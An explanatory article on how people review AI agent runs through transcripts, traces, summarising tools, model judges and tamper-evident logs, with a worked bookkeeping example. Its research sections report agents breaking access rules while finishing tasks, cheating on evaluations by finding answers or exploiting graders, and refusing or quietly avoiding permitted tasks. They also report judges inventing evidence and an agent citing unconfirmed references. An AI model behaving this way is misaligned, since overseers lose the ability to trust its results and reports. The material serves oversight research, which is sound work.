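# Reviewing what AI agents did: summaries of their runs, monitors of their internals, and cryptographic records

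## What does the record of an agent's run contain, and why is it hard to review?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email service. The model only produces text, so separate software, called the harness, passes it messages, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming, and OpenClaw is a harness that serves as a general-purpose assistant. Each run leaves a transcript, a step-by-step record of the instructions, the model's text, the tool calls and their results.

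Developers read transcripts to find bugs, and evaluators read them to check whether a test measured what it was meant to. A company whose agent has done something odd with a customer's data reads them to find out what happened. Transcripts are hard to review because they are often far too long to read, and usually only the harness that ran the agent writes them.

### One small task, step by step

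Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper at a small charity, asks an agent to find out how much the charity paid Harlow Catering in 2025 and email the total to her colleague Tom.

The harness starts the transcript with the standing instructions for the agent, a description of each available tool and Dana's request, and sends all of this to the model. The model replies with a sentence about its plan and a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is `list_files` and the argument is the folder `finance`. Nothing happens in the charity's files until the harness reads the request and runs the tool. The harness then adds the output, three filenames, to the transcript.

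Next the model calls `read_file` on `payroll_2025.csv`. The tool returns the names and salaries of fourteen staff, but the file lists no caterer. The model then asks a sub-agent, a second instance of a model with its own instructions, to add up the Harlow invoices in `invoices_2025.csv`. The sub-agent makes its own model calls and tool calls, which are often recorded in a separate file. Only its last line, which gives a total of £8,140 for eleven invoices, comes back into the main transcript. The main model calls `send_email`, the email service returns a message number, and the model writes its final answer, so Tom has the correct figure for what the charity paid.

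Some of these lines are better evidence than others. The model wrote the plan and the final answer, and either could be wrong. A tool call shows what the model requested. The salaries and the message number came from the tools, but a reader sees only the harness's copy of them. The harness also supplied the order and times of the lines.

Evaluators also distinguish the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In Dana's case, the outcome is whether Tom's inbox holds an email with the right number in it. The same guide notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and a harness together.

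### Tokens, traces and compaction

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short fragments. A common English word is often one token, while a long filename or account number may take several. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness normally resends the whole conversation each time, and the total number of tokens sent grows much faster than the transcript. An agent that makes 100 model calls and adds 1,000 tokens with each one produces a 100,000-token transcript, but the harness has sent the model about five million tokens. Anyone who quotes a run's length in tokens should say which total they mean.

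Engineers often store a run as a trace, a set of timed records called spans, in which a span for a large operation contains the spans for its parts. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity, has drafted a vocabulary for agents. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, `invoke_agent` marks a call to an agent and `execute_tool` marks a tool run. A single model call gets a span with the kind of operation and the model's name, under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Dana's task might look like this, with invented times in seconds:

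```
invoke_agent bookkeeper             0.0 – 38.4
  chat model-x                      0.1 –  2.9
  execute_tool list_files           3.0 –  3.2
  chat model-x                      3.3 –  5.8
  execute_tool read_file            5.9 –  6.1
  chat model-x                      6.2 –  9.0
  invoke_agent invoice_reader       9.1 – 27.5
    chat model-x                    9.2 – 12.0
    execute_tool read_file         12.1 – 12.4
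    chat model-x                   12.5 – 27.3
  chat model-x                     27.6 – 31.0
  execute_tool send_email          31.1 – 32.0
  chat model-x                     32.1 – 38.3
```

The inner `invoke_agent` line marks the handoff to a sub-agent. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises customers to have the calling agent write that span and the sub-agent write everything beneath it under its own name, so that a reader can see which agent passed work to which.

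A trace like this is useful for finding slow steps and runaway costs, but much less useful for finding out what an agent looked at. One of the two `read_file` lines above records the agent opening the payroll, but the trace doesn't show which. Spans can also hold the conversation, including the arguments and results of tool calls, but OpenTelemetry makes that content opt-in, warns that it is likely to contain sensitive information, and allows the recording software to filter or truncate it. There are good privacy reasons for this default, but an operator who never changed it may have a timeline of every run and no way to tell which file the agent opened.

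A model can take in only so much text in one call. When a long run approaches that limit, many harnesses compact the conversation by replacing the older text with a summary, usually written by a model. The agent then works from that summary. A reviewer puzzled by a later decision may find that the relevant instruction was in the original text but missing from the summary. If the harness saved only the current state of the conversation, the original text is gone. For Dana's task, a summary might read "searched the finance folder and located the invoice file", which would be accurate but leave out the payroll.

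### How long a person would need

The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises in what it calls an early case study. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that this produced 6,390 transcripts, ten for each model on each exercise, and that many were as long as a novel. Single runs can now be far longer. Transect, a tool that condenses transcripts for reviewers, has processed one of 13 million tokens.

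If a round ten million tokens are all distinct text, with none of it the same conversation sent again, they come to about 7.5 million words at three-quarters of an English word per token. That is about eighty novels. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 500 hours to read it all, or twelve and a half weeks at forty hours a week with no breaks.

These figures are assumptions, so I would treat the answer as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Transcripts contain a lot of code, file listings and error messages, which use more tokens per word, so the true word count is probably lower. But people need to read such material slowly to understand it. At 100 words a minute, the same 7.5 million words would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks.

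A random sample of one step in a hundred can give a fair picture of how an agent usually behaves, but it has only a 1% chance of including any particular step. It would probably miss the step involving the payroll file, which took a fifth of a second.

### A correct answer after the wrong files

A reviewer could check only the result instead of reading the transcript. Dana's total is right and Tom received his email, so an automatic grader would pass the run.

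A score can be misleadingly low or misleadingly high. The AI Security Institute examined the runs behind its pass rates and found that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another had triggered the model provider's policy filter in 30%. Those failures are weak evidence about whether the agents could have done the work. Anthropic reports that the model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Runs that pass when they should have failed matter more for oversight.

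In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 210 office-style tasks to measure how often this happens. The tasks cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering, and most run against simulated services. All the requests are benign, such as processing a refund or reviewing an insurance claim. In the main experiments, an average of 4.6 agents with different roles share each task. Each task has hidden rules about which role may use which tools, which records are in scope and what the agents may tell one another. The agents see the goal, their role and their tools. After the run, a program compares the recorded actions with the rules.

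Safety adherence runs from 0 to 1 and averages three scores, for ordinary tools, access to resources such as files and records, and the flow of information. Each serious breach costs 0.30 of a score and each minor one 0.15, so four serious breaches take a score to zero. The authors tested ten pairings of model and harness. Half of them appear here:

| Model and harness | Task completion | Safety adherence | Resource access alone | Adherence in runs at least 80% complete |
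|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed the most work of any pairing but broke many rules, and the safest pairing completed much less. Agents did not always behave well in runs that came close to completing the task, as the last column shows, although those figures come from a sample of the tasks. Moving from OpenClaw to the vendor's own harness raised completion for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, but adherence fell for GPT-5.4 and rose for Opus 4.6. In a separate comparison, teams had lower adherence than single agents, at 0.64 against 0.91 on ordinary tools and 0.63 against 0.85 on resources.

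The paper's text gives 0.32 as the best score on a combined measure of safety, completion and stability under disturbance. The correct figure is probably 0.41, because the results table lists that score for Gemini 3.1 Pro and applying the paper's formula to Gemini's averages gives roughly the same number.

I think this is less alarming than it looks from the raw numbers. The minor breaches include any call to a tool that the role did not need, which may be wasteful without being dangerous. The checker counts every repeat in full, so an agent that takes more steps has more chances to lose points, which could explain some of the link between long runs and low scores. The resource score is also narrower than its name implies, because it counts only calls to record-opening tools that were off-limits or unnecessary for the role. Opening the wrong customer's file with a permitted tool counts toward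 a different score, for the validity of actions. Each pairing attempted each task only once.

None of that changes the basic finding that an agent can complete a task without complying with the rules. A grader that saw only the final answers would have missed nearly all of the violations. A limitation of the paper's method is that the actions for Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw came from session files written by the harness itself, although the evidence was meant to come from channels that the agents could not manipulate.

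### Understanding a record and believing it

So a reviewer of Dana's run has to work out both what the record means and whether to believe it. Observability is how well an observer can tell from the available signals what a system did. Auditability is whether someone who does not trust the operator can check a statement about what the system did. The two are easy to confuse because the same log often has to serve both purposes, but a log can do well on one and fail on the other. A searchable timeline with every argument and result makes a run highly observable, but if the operator can edit the database that holds it, an outsider has no particular reason to accept it. A reviewer can trust a log that nobody can alter, but will learn almost nothing useful from it if it holds only the names of tools.

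Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, try to pin down what an outsider would need. Their example is an agent that queries customer records and sends an email, after which the recipient complains that it disclosed something it should not have. They list five conditions for a defensible verdict:

- the record lets an auditor reconstruct the actions that matter, with enough detail about each
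- it covers the context, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents
- it contains what an auditor needs to decide whether the agent complied with a given rule
- it lets the auditor trace responsibility back along the chain of people, agents and tools
- its integrity has some protection, so that nobody can quietly change it afterwards

Reviewers need context, and its importance is easy to underrate. In the email case, the record might show the query and the message but omit that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second version. Without those steps, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent worked properly or got around the check.

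Nian and colleagues point out that a compliance check can find a rule kept, broken or undecidable. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the result is undecidable however many events the log holds. Suppose the charity requires the director's approval before anyone opens a payroll file. Checking Dana's run against that rule requires the filename and some record of approvals. The span tree above has neither, so the result is undecidable.

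The position paper surveys rival approaches based on its authors' own reading of them. By that reading, only two have any protection against tampering, and the paper counts the integrity of evidence among the most neglected conditions.

Most of the proposed protections rest on two ideas from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash, so anyone who kept the original hash can detect the change.

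A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the message has changed or the signature came from a different key.

If Dana's harness signs the transcript and gives Tom its hash on the day of the run, he can check next month whether his copy is the one the harness signed. He can't use the signature or hash to check whether the harness recorded the run correctly. If the transcript shows that the agent opened two files, the agent may still have opened a third.

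## How do tools condense agent runs into something an expert can read?

Tools that condense transcripts help with the first of a reviewer's two problems, working out what the record means. They start from the record the harness wrote, so any mistake or gap in it carries over into the condensed version. Inspect Scout, an open-source program that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the software group Meridian Labs, runs checks over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, searches and sorts large collections of runs. Transect, a newer package from AISI and Meridian Labs, works on top of Inspect Scout and produces an interactive report on one long run.

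These tools combine a handful of basic operations. The table applies each one to Dana's request, with invented results.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Result for Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting events | One transcript | A list of recorded facts | `read_file` on `payroll_2025.csv`, second tool call |
| Labelling phases | One transcript and a list of activities | Labelled stretches of the run | Finding the file, adding up invoices, sending the total |
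| Scoring against a rubric | One transcript and written criteria | A label or score, with a reason | Opened a file the task did not need: yes |
| Searching and clustering | Results from many transcripts | Named groups with counts | 37 of 500 runs opened a file they did not need |
| Summarising summaries | Many short summaries | One overview | Mostly invoice queries, answered correctly |

The payroll file appears in the first, third and fourth rows but is missing from the second and last. The third and fourth rows include it only because someone wrote a rubric that covered unnecessary files.

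### Extracting recorded events

The method that takes the least compute is to extract facts from the transcript without a language model. A program copies out what the harness recorded in a fixed format, such as which tool ran, how many tokens a call used and whether it returned an error. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives the example of a scanner (Inspect Scout's term for any automated check) that finds agents trying to call tools they don't have. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with message and token totals and searches for standard error text such as "command not found". The guide draws on the practice of AISI, the evaluation group METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several others.

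The output leaves out the agent's prose and reasoning, but the entries it keeps are exact copies from the record. Each entry keeps its position in the transcript, so a reviewer can open the source at that point. Running the program again gives the same list. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transect* that an event missing from the record may still have happened.

Simple searches also fail when the behaviour has no fixed wording. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a model that scored unexpectedly badly on hacking exercises. They read a few of the low-scoring runs and found that the agent had declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. They then searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed other clear ones that used none of these expressions.

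### Dividing a run into labelled phases

A reviewer of a very long run needs something like a table of contents. To make one, an analyst lists and defines the activities. A language model then reads the run in order and labels each stretch with an activity, and a program merges neighbouring stretches that share a label. The reviewer can then go straight to the part that matters.

Transect's users write one list of labels for a whole family of evaluations before they analyse the runs they want to compare. The package adds a none-of-the-above label if the list lacks one, because a model that has to choose among unsuitable labels can be consistently wrong.

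The labels depend on how much of the run the labelling model sees. By default, Transect's built-in phase scanner gives it up to 300 characters of each message, up to 300 of any recorded reasoning, and the names of the tools. For Dana's agent, it would see that `read_file` ran, but not which file was read unless the agent mentioned the name. Some turns take their label from the surrounding phase without a model reading them, so an unbroken band of colour in the report does not mean a model classified every step. The underlying tables record the basis for each label.

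Readers can trace a Transect report back to its source fairly easily, since each phase opens to show excerpts from the transcript, with optional links to the full text. Transect takes those excerpts from the original files each time it generates the report, so an organisation that deletes its transcripts and keeps only the analysis can regenerate the labels but not the evidence for them. When an agent has attempted a task several times and the user doesn't choose an attempt, Transect picks the earliest one recorded as successful, so a reviewer looking for problems should choose the attempt themselves.

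*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a tool that splits each turn into what the agent observed, thought and did, and then labels the passages that indicate a behaviour. Each label is attached to a particular passage, so a reviewer who doubts it can check the relevant words. After labelling, the tool divides the run into sessions and writes a short summary of each, which leaves out far more detail.

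### Scoring against a rubric

A model judge is a language model that reads a transcript and scores or labels it by a written rubric. Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search with a judge that chose among four labels: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal in which it never tries. The judge read whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the judge sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they rewrote its prompt to clarify its task.

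CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a more elaborate version. Each judge receives three things:

- a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and does not count, and an "other" category
- the transcript, including tool calls and their results
- the original score and, where one exists, the intended solution

Three different models act as judges and read this package. For each suspected case, a judge returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with judges that flag too much and having people weed out the false alarms, since a person may never see a case that no judge flags. The judges became much more reliable on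 hacking exercises once they had the intended solution to compare against.

The right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the purpose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone searching logs for deleted databases will get few hits and can check them all by hand, so missed cases are the main worry. But someone estimating how a common behaviour affects success needs a judge that makes few errors of either kind.

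A rubric score omits anything the rubric doesn't cover. CAISI's "other" category captures some of what would be missed, but only conduct that a judge identifies as cheating. Reviewers can easily trace a judge's findings to the transcript if the judge has to cite its evidence. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring line numbers or quoted passages because judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. Citations let reviewers catch these errors quickly.

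Rubrics can also reduce each run to a short set of labels. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, for a total of 4,644 runs. A judge labelled every run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's more often left them unstated. The labels preserve enough about an agent's manner that, in a separate set of runs, a simple classifier given only the labels could identify which of two models was responsible 92.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. But Dana could not learn from any of the 23 labels that her agent had opened the payroll.

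### Searching and clustering across runs

An evaluator with a thousand runs usually wants to know which problems recur. In Docent, the user asks a question and a coding agent writes a script, called an Analysis Plan, to answer it. Transluce describes two main kinds of step in these plans. A query step selects or counts records by fixed rules, as an ordinary database does. A reading step sends the selected records to a language model with a prompt.

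In Transluce's example, a query returns 100 transcripts. A reading step then uses a separate model call for each transcript to check whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, why. A second query gathers the 100 answers into one list, and a final reading step groups the failures by root cause in a single model call. That call includes only the answers, not the transcripts.

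A reviewer can read the script to see which runs the analyst selected and what they asked the model, then change a prompt and run the script again. The script then repeats only the steps whose inputs have changed and reuses stored results for the rest.

An older approach to grouping texts relies mostly on arithmetic. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A procedure called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups settle. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies this to a small system that decides whether to grant access. The system's final answers fell into five groups. One held 58 answers that followed a particular rule for allowing access, another held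 37 that apologised and refused, and the other three held one answer each.

A language model named each group from a sample of three traces, so the description of the largest group is based on about 5% of its members. The user treated the three solitary answers as negligible. That makes sense for someone trying to improve an agent's usual performance, but a reviewer looking for a rare breach would want to read those three first.

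### Summarising summaries

Anthropic built two early systems that condensed records in layers. Clio, published in 2024, summarized ordinary conversations between people and Claude. A model wrote short descriptions of each conversation, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a model gave each group a title and summary. Grouping these groups in turn produced a hierarchy that an analyst could browse from broad topics to narrow ones. The published analyses showed only groups, so that Anthropic could study how people used Claude without exposing what any one person had written.

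In 2025 Anthropic described hierarchical summarisation for monitoring computer use, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A model summarised each interaction, and a second pass combined those summaries to describe the overall pattern of use. This was meant to catch misuse that no single interaction reveals, such as thousands of clicks on advertisements from the same account, which may be fraud.

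Later work uses both ideas. Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, a study of which tasks people bring to Claude. Song and colleagues then drew on the index's categories to choose tasks for AgentHabit. The Docent Agent, which plans and runs these analyses from inside a programmer's coding tool, applies layering to agent runs. In one workflow from Transluce, a judge identifies the main failure in each transcript, and the tool groups the failures, then subdivides each group until the categories are specific enough for a developer to act on.

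Layering makes it harder to trace a claim back to its source. Transluce warns that each step can cite only the items passed directly into it. A top-level report built only from group summaries can cite only those summaries, so the reviewer has to go down through the plan one layer at a time to reach a transcript. This is tedious but possible for any claim in the report. It doesn't reveal what an early summary left out, because there is no claim to trace. If the first summary of Dana's run had omitted the payroll file, a reviewer could check every citation in the final report and still not find it.

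### What Transect showed about one research run

Pilditch and colleagues tested Transect on a machine-learning research run by an agent from CRUX, an initiative that conducts what it calls shadow evaluations. In these, an agent receives the research question behind a finished but unpublished human paper and has to produce its own manuscript.

This question concerned models that classify tables of data. When new data drift away from such a model's training data, its accuracy may or may not fall. The agent had to devise a detector that could tell harmful from harmless drift without access to the correct answers. The detector had to outperform a set of standard methods and pass a test, fixed in advance, that could prove it wrong. The agent also had to review its own manuscript and judge it worthy of a machine-learning conference. A human operator could help with practical obstacles over Telegram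 but did not direct the research.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.7 running in OpenClaw. Its main instance, the orchestrator, made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from the operator and went through 8 compactions. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the orchestrator delegated.

Transect laid all this out on one timeline, numbered by the orchestrator's 580 outputs. The lower layers show recorded events: the size of the agent's context, the operator's messages, the launch and return of each sub-agent, and the first appearance of each reference. Above them are two bands of labels assigned by a model judge, Opus 4.7. One band uses ten general research activities, such as hypothesising, debugging and writing up. The other uses activities specific to this task and contains 129 phases. The judge labelled every output five times, reading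 its full text and tool arguments along with up to three outputs on either side, and the timeline shows the most frequent label. Grey strips beneath the bands mark where the five readings disagreed.

The agent began with a long stretch of practical work, sorting out permissions and finding out what tools it had. Operator messages were frequent during this stretch, and most of the early reading of other people's research came after it. In the middle of the run, the agent alternated between building a benchmark, running detectors on it and trying to disprove its own claim. The last part was mostly drafting and self-review, with sub-agents writing sections, checking citations and acting as reviewers.

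Very little of the orchestrator's work looked like having ideas. The judge labelled 56 outputs as reflecting, 27 as interpreting evidence and only two as hypothesising. In both of those, the orchestrator had already proposed a detector and was asking a sub-agent to derive theoretical results for it. The distribution of tokens is consistent with this:

| Activity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Self-review | 7.8 million |
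| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | about 2.2 million |
| Devising a solution | about 22,000 |

Pilditch and colleagues measure the run in new-work tokens, which count both newly read and newly written text. The whole run used 14.5 million. Self-review and writing used about three-quarters of these, and devising a solution used about 0.15%. Sub-agents dealing with citations used about 5 million, many of them while the orchestrator was drafting and reviewing. Pilditch and colleagues think the literature search may have served mainly to support the manuscript rather than to suggest new directions.

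A score for the finished paper would have hidden nearly all of this, including how much human help the agent received with its environment and the fact that most of the effort went into polishing. It also would have given the evaluators nothing to change. With the timeline, they can set up the permissions beforehand, or require the agent to compare several ideas before it starts drafting, and see whether the next run looks different.

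The count of two hypothesising outputs may be too low. Pilditch and colleagues say that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the judge, which could give each output only one label, may have missed hypotheses mixed in with other work. A large share of the work was also delegated to sub-agents, and the activity labels cover only the orchestrator's outputs. A sub-agent's label describes what the orchestrator asked it to do, which may differ from what it did, and the activity totals count a sub-agent's tokens under whatever the orchestrator was doing when it launched the sub-agent. If a sub-agent had an idea during a citation check, neither the labels nor the token counts would show it as an idea.

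All five readings matched on 81.7% of the general labels and 82.1% of the task-specific ones, so the judge was fairly consistent. But all five came from the same model, which had also done the research. Nobody had independently labelled the outputs to check whether the judge was right.

Pilditch and colleagues also wrote a scanner to trace how the agents passed work to one another through shared files. Across 131 sessions, it recorded 922 cases of one session reading a file that another had written. Two-thirds concerned the manuscript folder, and 102 concerned the draft of a single section. In one case, the scanner recorded a sub-agent that had been told to fix five major and four minor problems with the paper's presentation opening the review that listed them. A reviewer can then check the later edits to see which problems it addressed. The purpose of most of the exchanges remains unknown,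 because rules and model judges together could label only 364 of the 922.

Two events being close together on a timeline doesn't show that one caused the other. After 18 of the 57 operator messages and 3 of the 8 compactions, a new phase began within three orchestrator tool calls. The messages may have redirected the agent, or the operator may have been replying to a change already under way.

The last comparison was between the references in the agent's paper and those in the human paper. Of the agent's 46 references, 20 appeared in at least one public registry of publications and 8 more matched by title, which left 18 unconfirmed. The human paper had 69 references, and only 4 were unconfirmed. Unconfirmed references may be real, but someone would have to check all 18 before relying on the agent's paper.

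### Broken tests and cheating agents

Reviewers have found more faulty tests than they probably expected. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent on τ-Bench Airline, a test where an agent handles a simulated airline customer's requests under a written policy. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. Two model judges then read each transcript alongside the official answer, without seeing the grade, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked every question by hand.

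The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. The usual score for this test is the share of tasks an agent gets right on every one of several attempts, in this case five. Across 13 models, this score averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

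Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails will always raise the average, so the doubling matters only if those tasks were broken. The hand checks support that, as does another group's earlier work, which identified many of the same faults. The two averages also imply that agents succeeded in all five attempts on only about 1.6% of the faulty half of the tasks. The original score therefore reflected the test's mistakes as well as the agents' ability.

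The same transcripts showed a weakness that the score did not reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often.

When Transluce launched Docent, it reported that agents on InterCode, a test that includes hacking exercises, were calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. In the AI Security Institute's early case study, two agents called a tool in fewer than half their turns, although their instructions required a tool call every turn. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages included some form of the claim that the task was impossible with the information provided.

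CAISI went through its old evaluation records looking for cheating, by which it meant solving a task with information the agent wasn't supposed to have, or satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. People checked every successful case, and CAISI published these results in late 2025:

| Test | Tasks | Confirmed successful cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 40 | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
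| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 498 | o4-mini on five tasks, o3 on two |
| CVE-Bench, known software vulnerabilities | 15 | At least five models, on several tasks |

Successful cheating was rare on the first two tests. o4-mini cheated successfully on 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, too few to change its overall score much. Cheating was a more serious problem on CVE-Bench, which had few tasks and where several models found the same loopholes. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models CAISI checked tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. CAISI notes that its judges may have missed other cases.

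More recent models still do this. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model judge reviewed runs from the institute's own hacking tests and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, either by breaking the rules or by going outside the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and the institute suspects that the details of training matter more. It treats the rates as lower bounds. Its staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and they know of no case in which cheating inflated one.

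Some of what CAISI counted as cheating broke no rule given to the agent. The instructions for Cybench had not forbidden looking up the answers, and those for CVE-Bench had not required the agent to use the vulnerability in question. CAISI has since rewritten the rules, and it has decided to run its coding tests offline and restrict internet access in its hacking tests. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its judges.

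## How often do summaries and model judges mislead the reviewer?

A condensed account of a run can mislead a reviewer in several ways. Dana's agent emailed the correct catering total but also opened the payroll. A report on that run could:

- leave out the step that matters, by describing the search for the invoices without mentioning the payroll file
- make a claim the transcript doesn't support, such as that Dana approved the email before it went out
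- repeat the agent's own account as fact, if the agent had written that it opened only the invoices
- put the wrong label on a step, for example by classing the payroll file as necessary for the task
- reach a verdict that depends on the analyst, because a rubric about unnecessary files would fail the run and a rubric about the total would pass it

Most of the available measurements concern whether a model can find the step where a run went wrong.

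### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Models did badly in early tests of finding errors in agents' traces. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces of agents answering research questions and repairing software. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in them, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. Eight models then tried to identify the location and category of each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. The software traces were too long for three of the models to process. The researchers had given the software agent extra constraints to provoke mistakes, so the mix of errors may not be typical of ordinary use.

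*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. With the best method for each task, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the shorter runs, GPT-4o named the right step about 13% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with 19% for random guessing. People found the work hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own.

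Scores on Who&When have since risen. *DAAF* (2026) reports step-level accuracy of 48.0% on runs by automatically assembled teams and 25.9% on runs by a hand-built team. *CatchBench* (2026) puts eight judges in a single band on the automatically assembled runs. With only 126 of these runs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between judges could easily be due to chance. *RecordRoute* (2026) draws on 6,257 failures from Who&When Pro, a much larger successor.

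The original Who&When logs also show only what each agent wrote, not what it had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that people could not reliably settle at least 21% of the cases from such logs. They built a new set of 220 failed runs that includes the inputs and system settings. A model that could search the full traces named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%, but its step score fell to 17% without the inputs and settings. Letting it re-run parts of the task to check its answers raised the step score only from 30.3% to 33.3%. In all these tests, the model was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the searching model's step score dropped to 26.1%.

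In one of the three systems, models located the decisive mistake 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% of the time when it fell in the last third. An early planning error may have no visible effect until much later.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested more recent models on 1,423 runs of software repair, terminal use and biological data analysis. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. Six models then did the same job. The table covers the 600 software runs, of which 306 had failed. Its last row gives the calculated score of a rule that flags every run.

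| Judge | First mistake located exactly | Located within three steps | Failed runs caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
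| Flagging every run | – | – | 100% | 51.0% |

The best exact score was 32.3% on the terminal runs and 63.2% on the biology runs. The biology runs average only ten steps, and only 38 of them failed. Allowing three steps of leeway roughly doubles the software scores, which may be good enough for a reviewer who will read the surrounding steps.

The human annotators agreed with each other fairly well about which step came first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So the models' low scores aren't simply due to the question being impossible to answer. Newer models than these six may do better, and training seems to help. Rahman and colleagues report that a small model trained on their labels located mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. Their preprint is unfinished in places, and the figure meant to show that accuracy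 falls with length within each kind of task is still a placeholder.

### Failures with no decisive step

"The step where it went wrong" can also mean different things. Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 4, and another agent, whose job is to check dates, misses the error at step 9. Zhang and colleagues would call step 4 the decisive step, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 9, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. A judge that analyzes runs the same way on both benchmarks could therefore score well on one and badly on the other.

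Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed their task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence can't distinguish between plausible causes, but a rubric that requires a step number doesn't allow that verdict.

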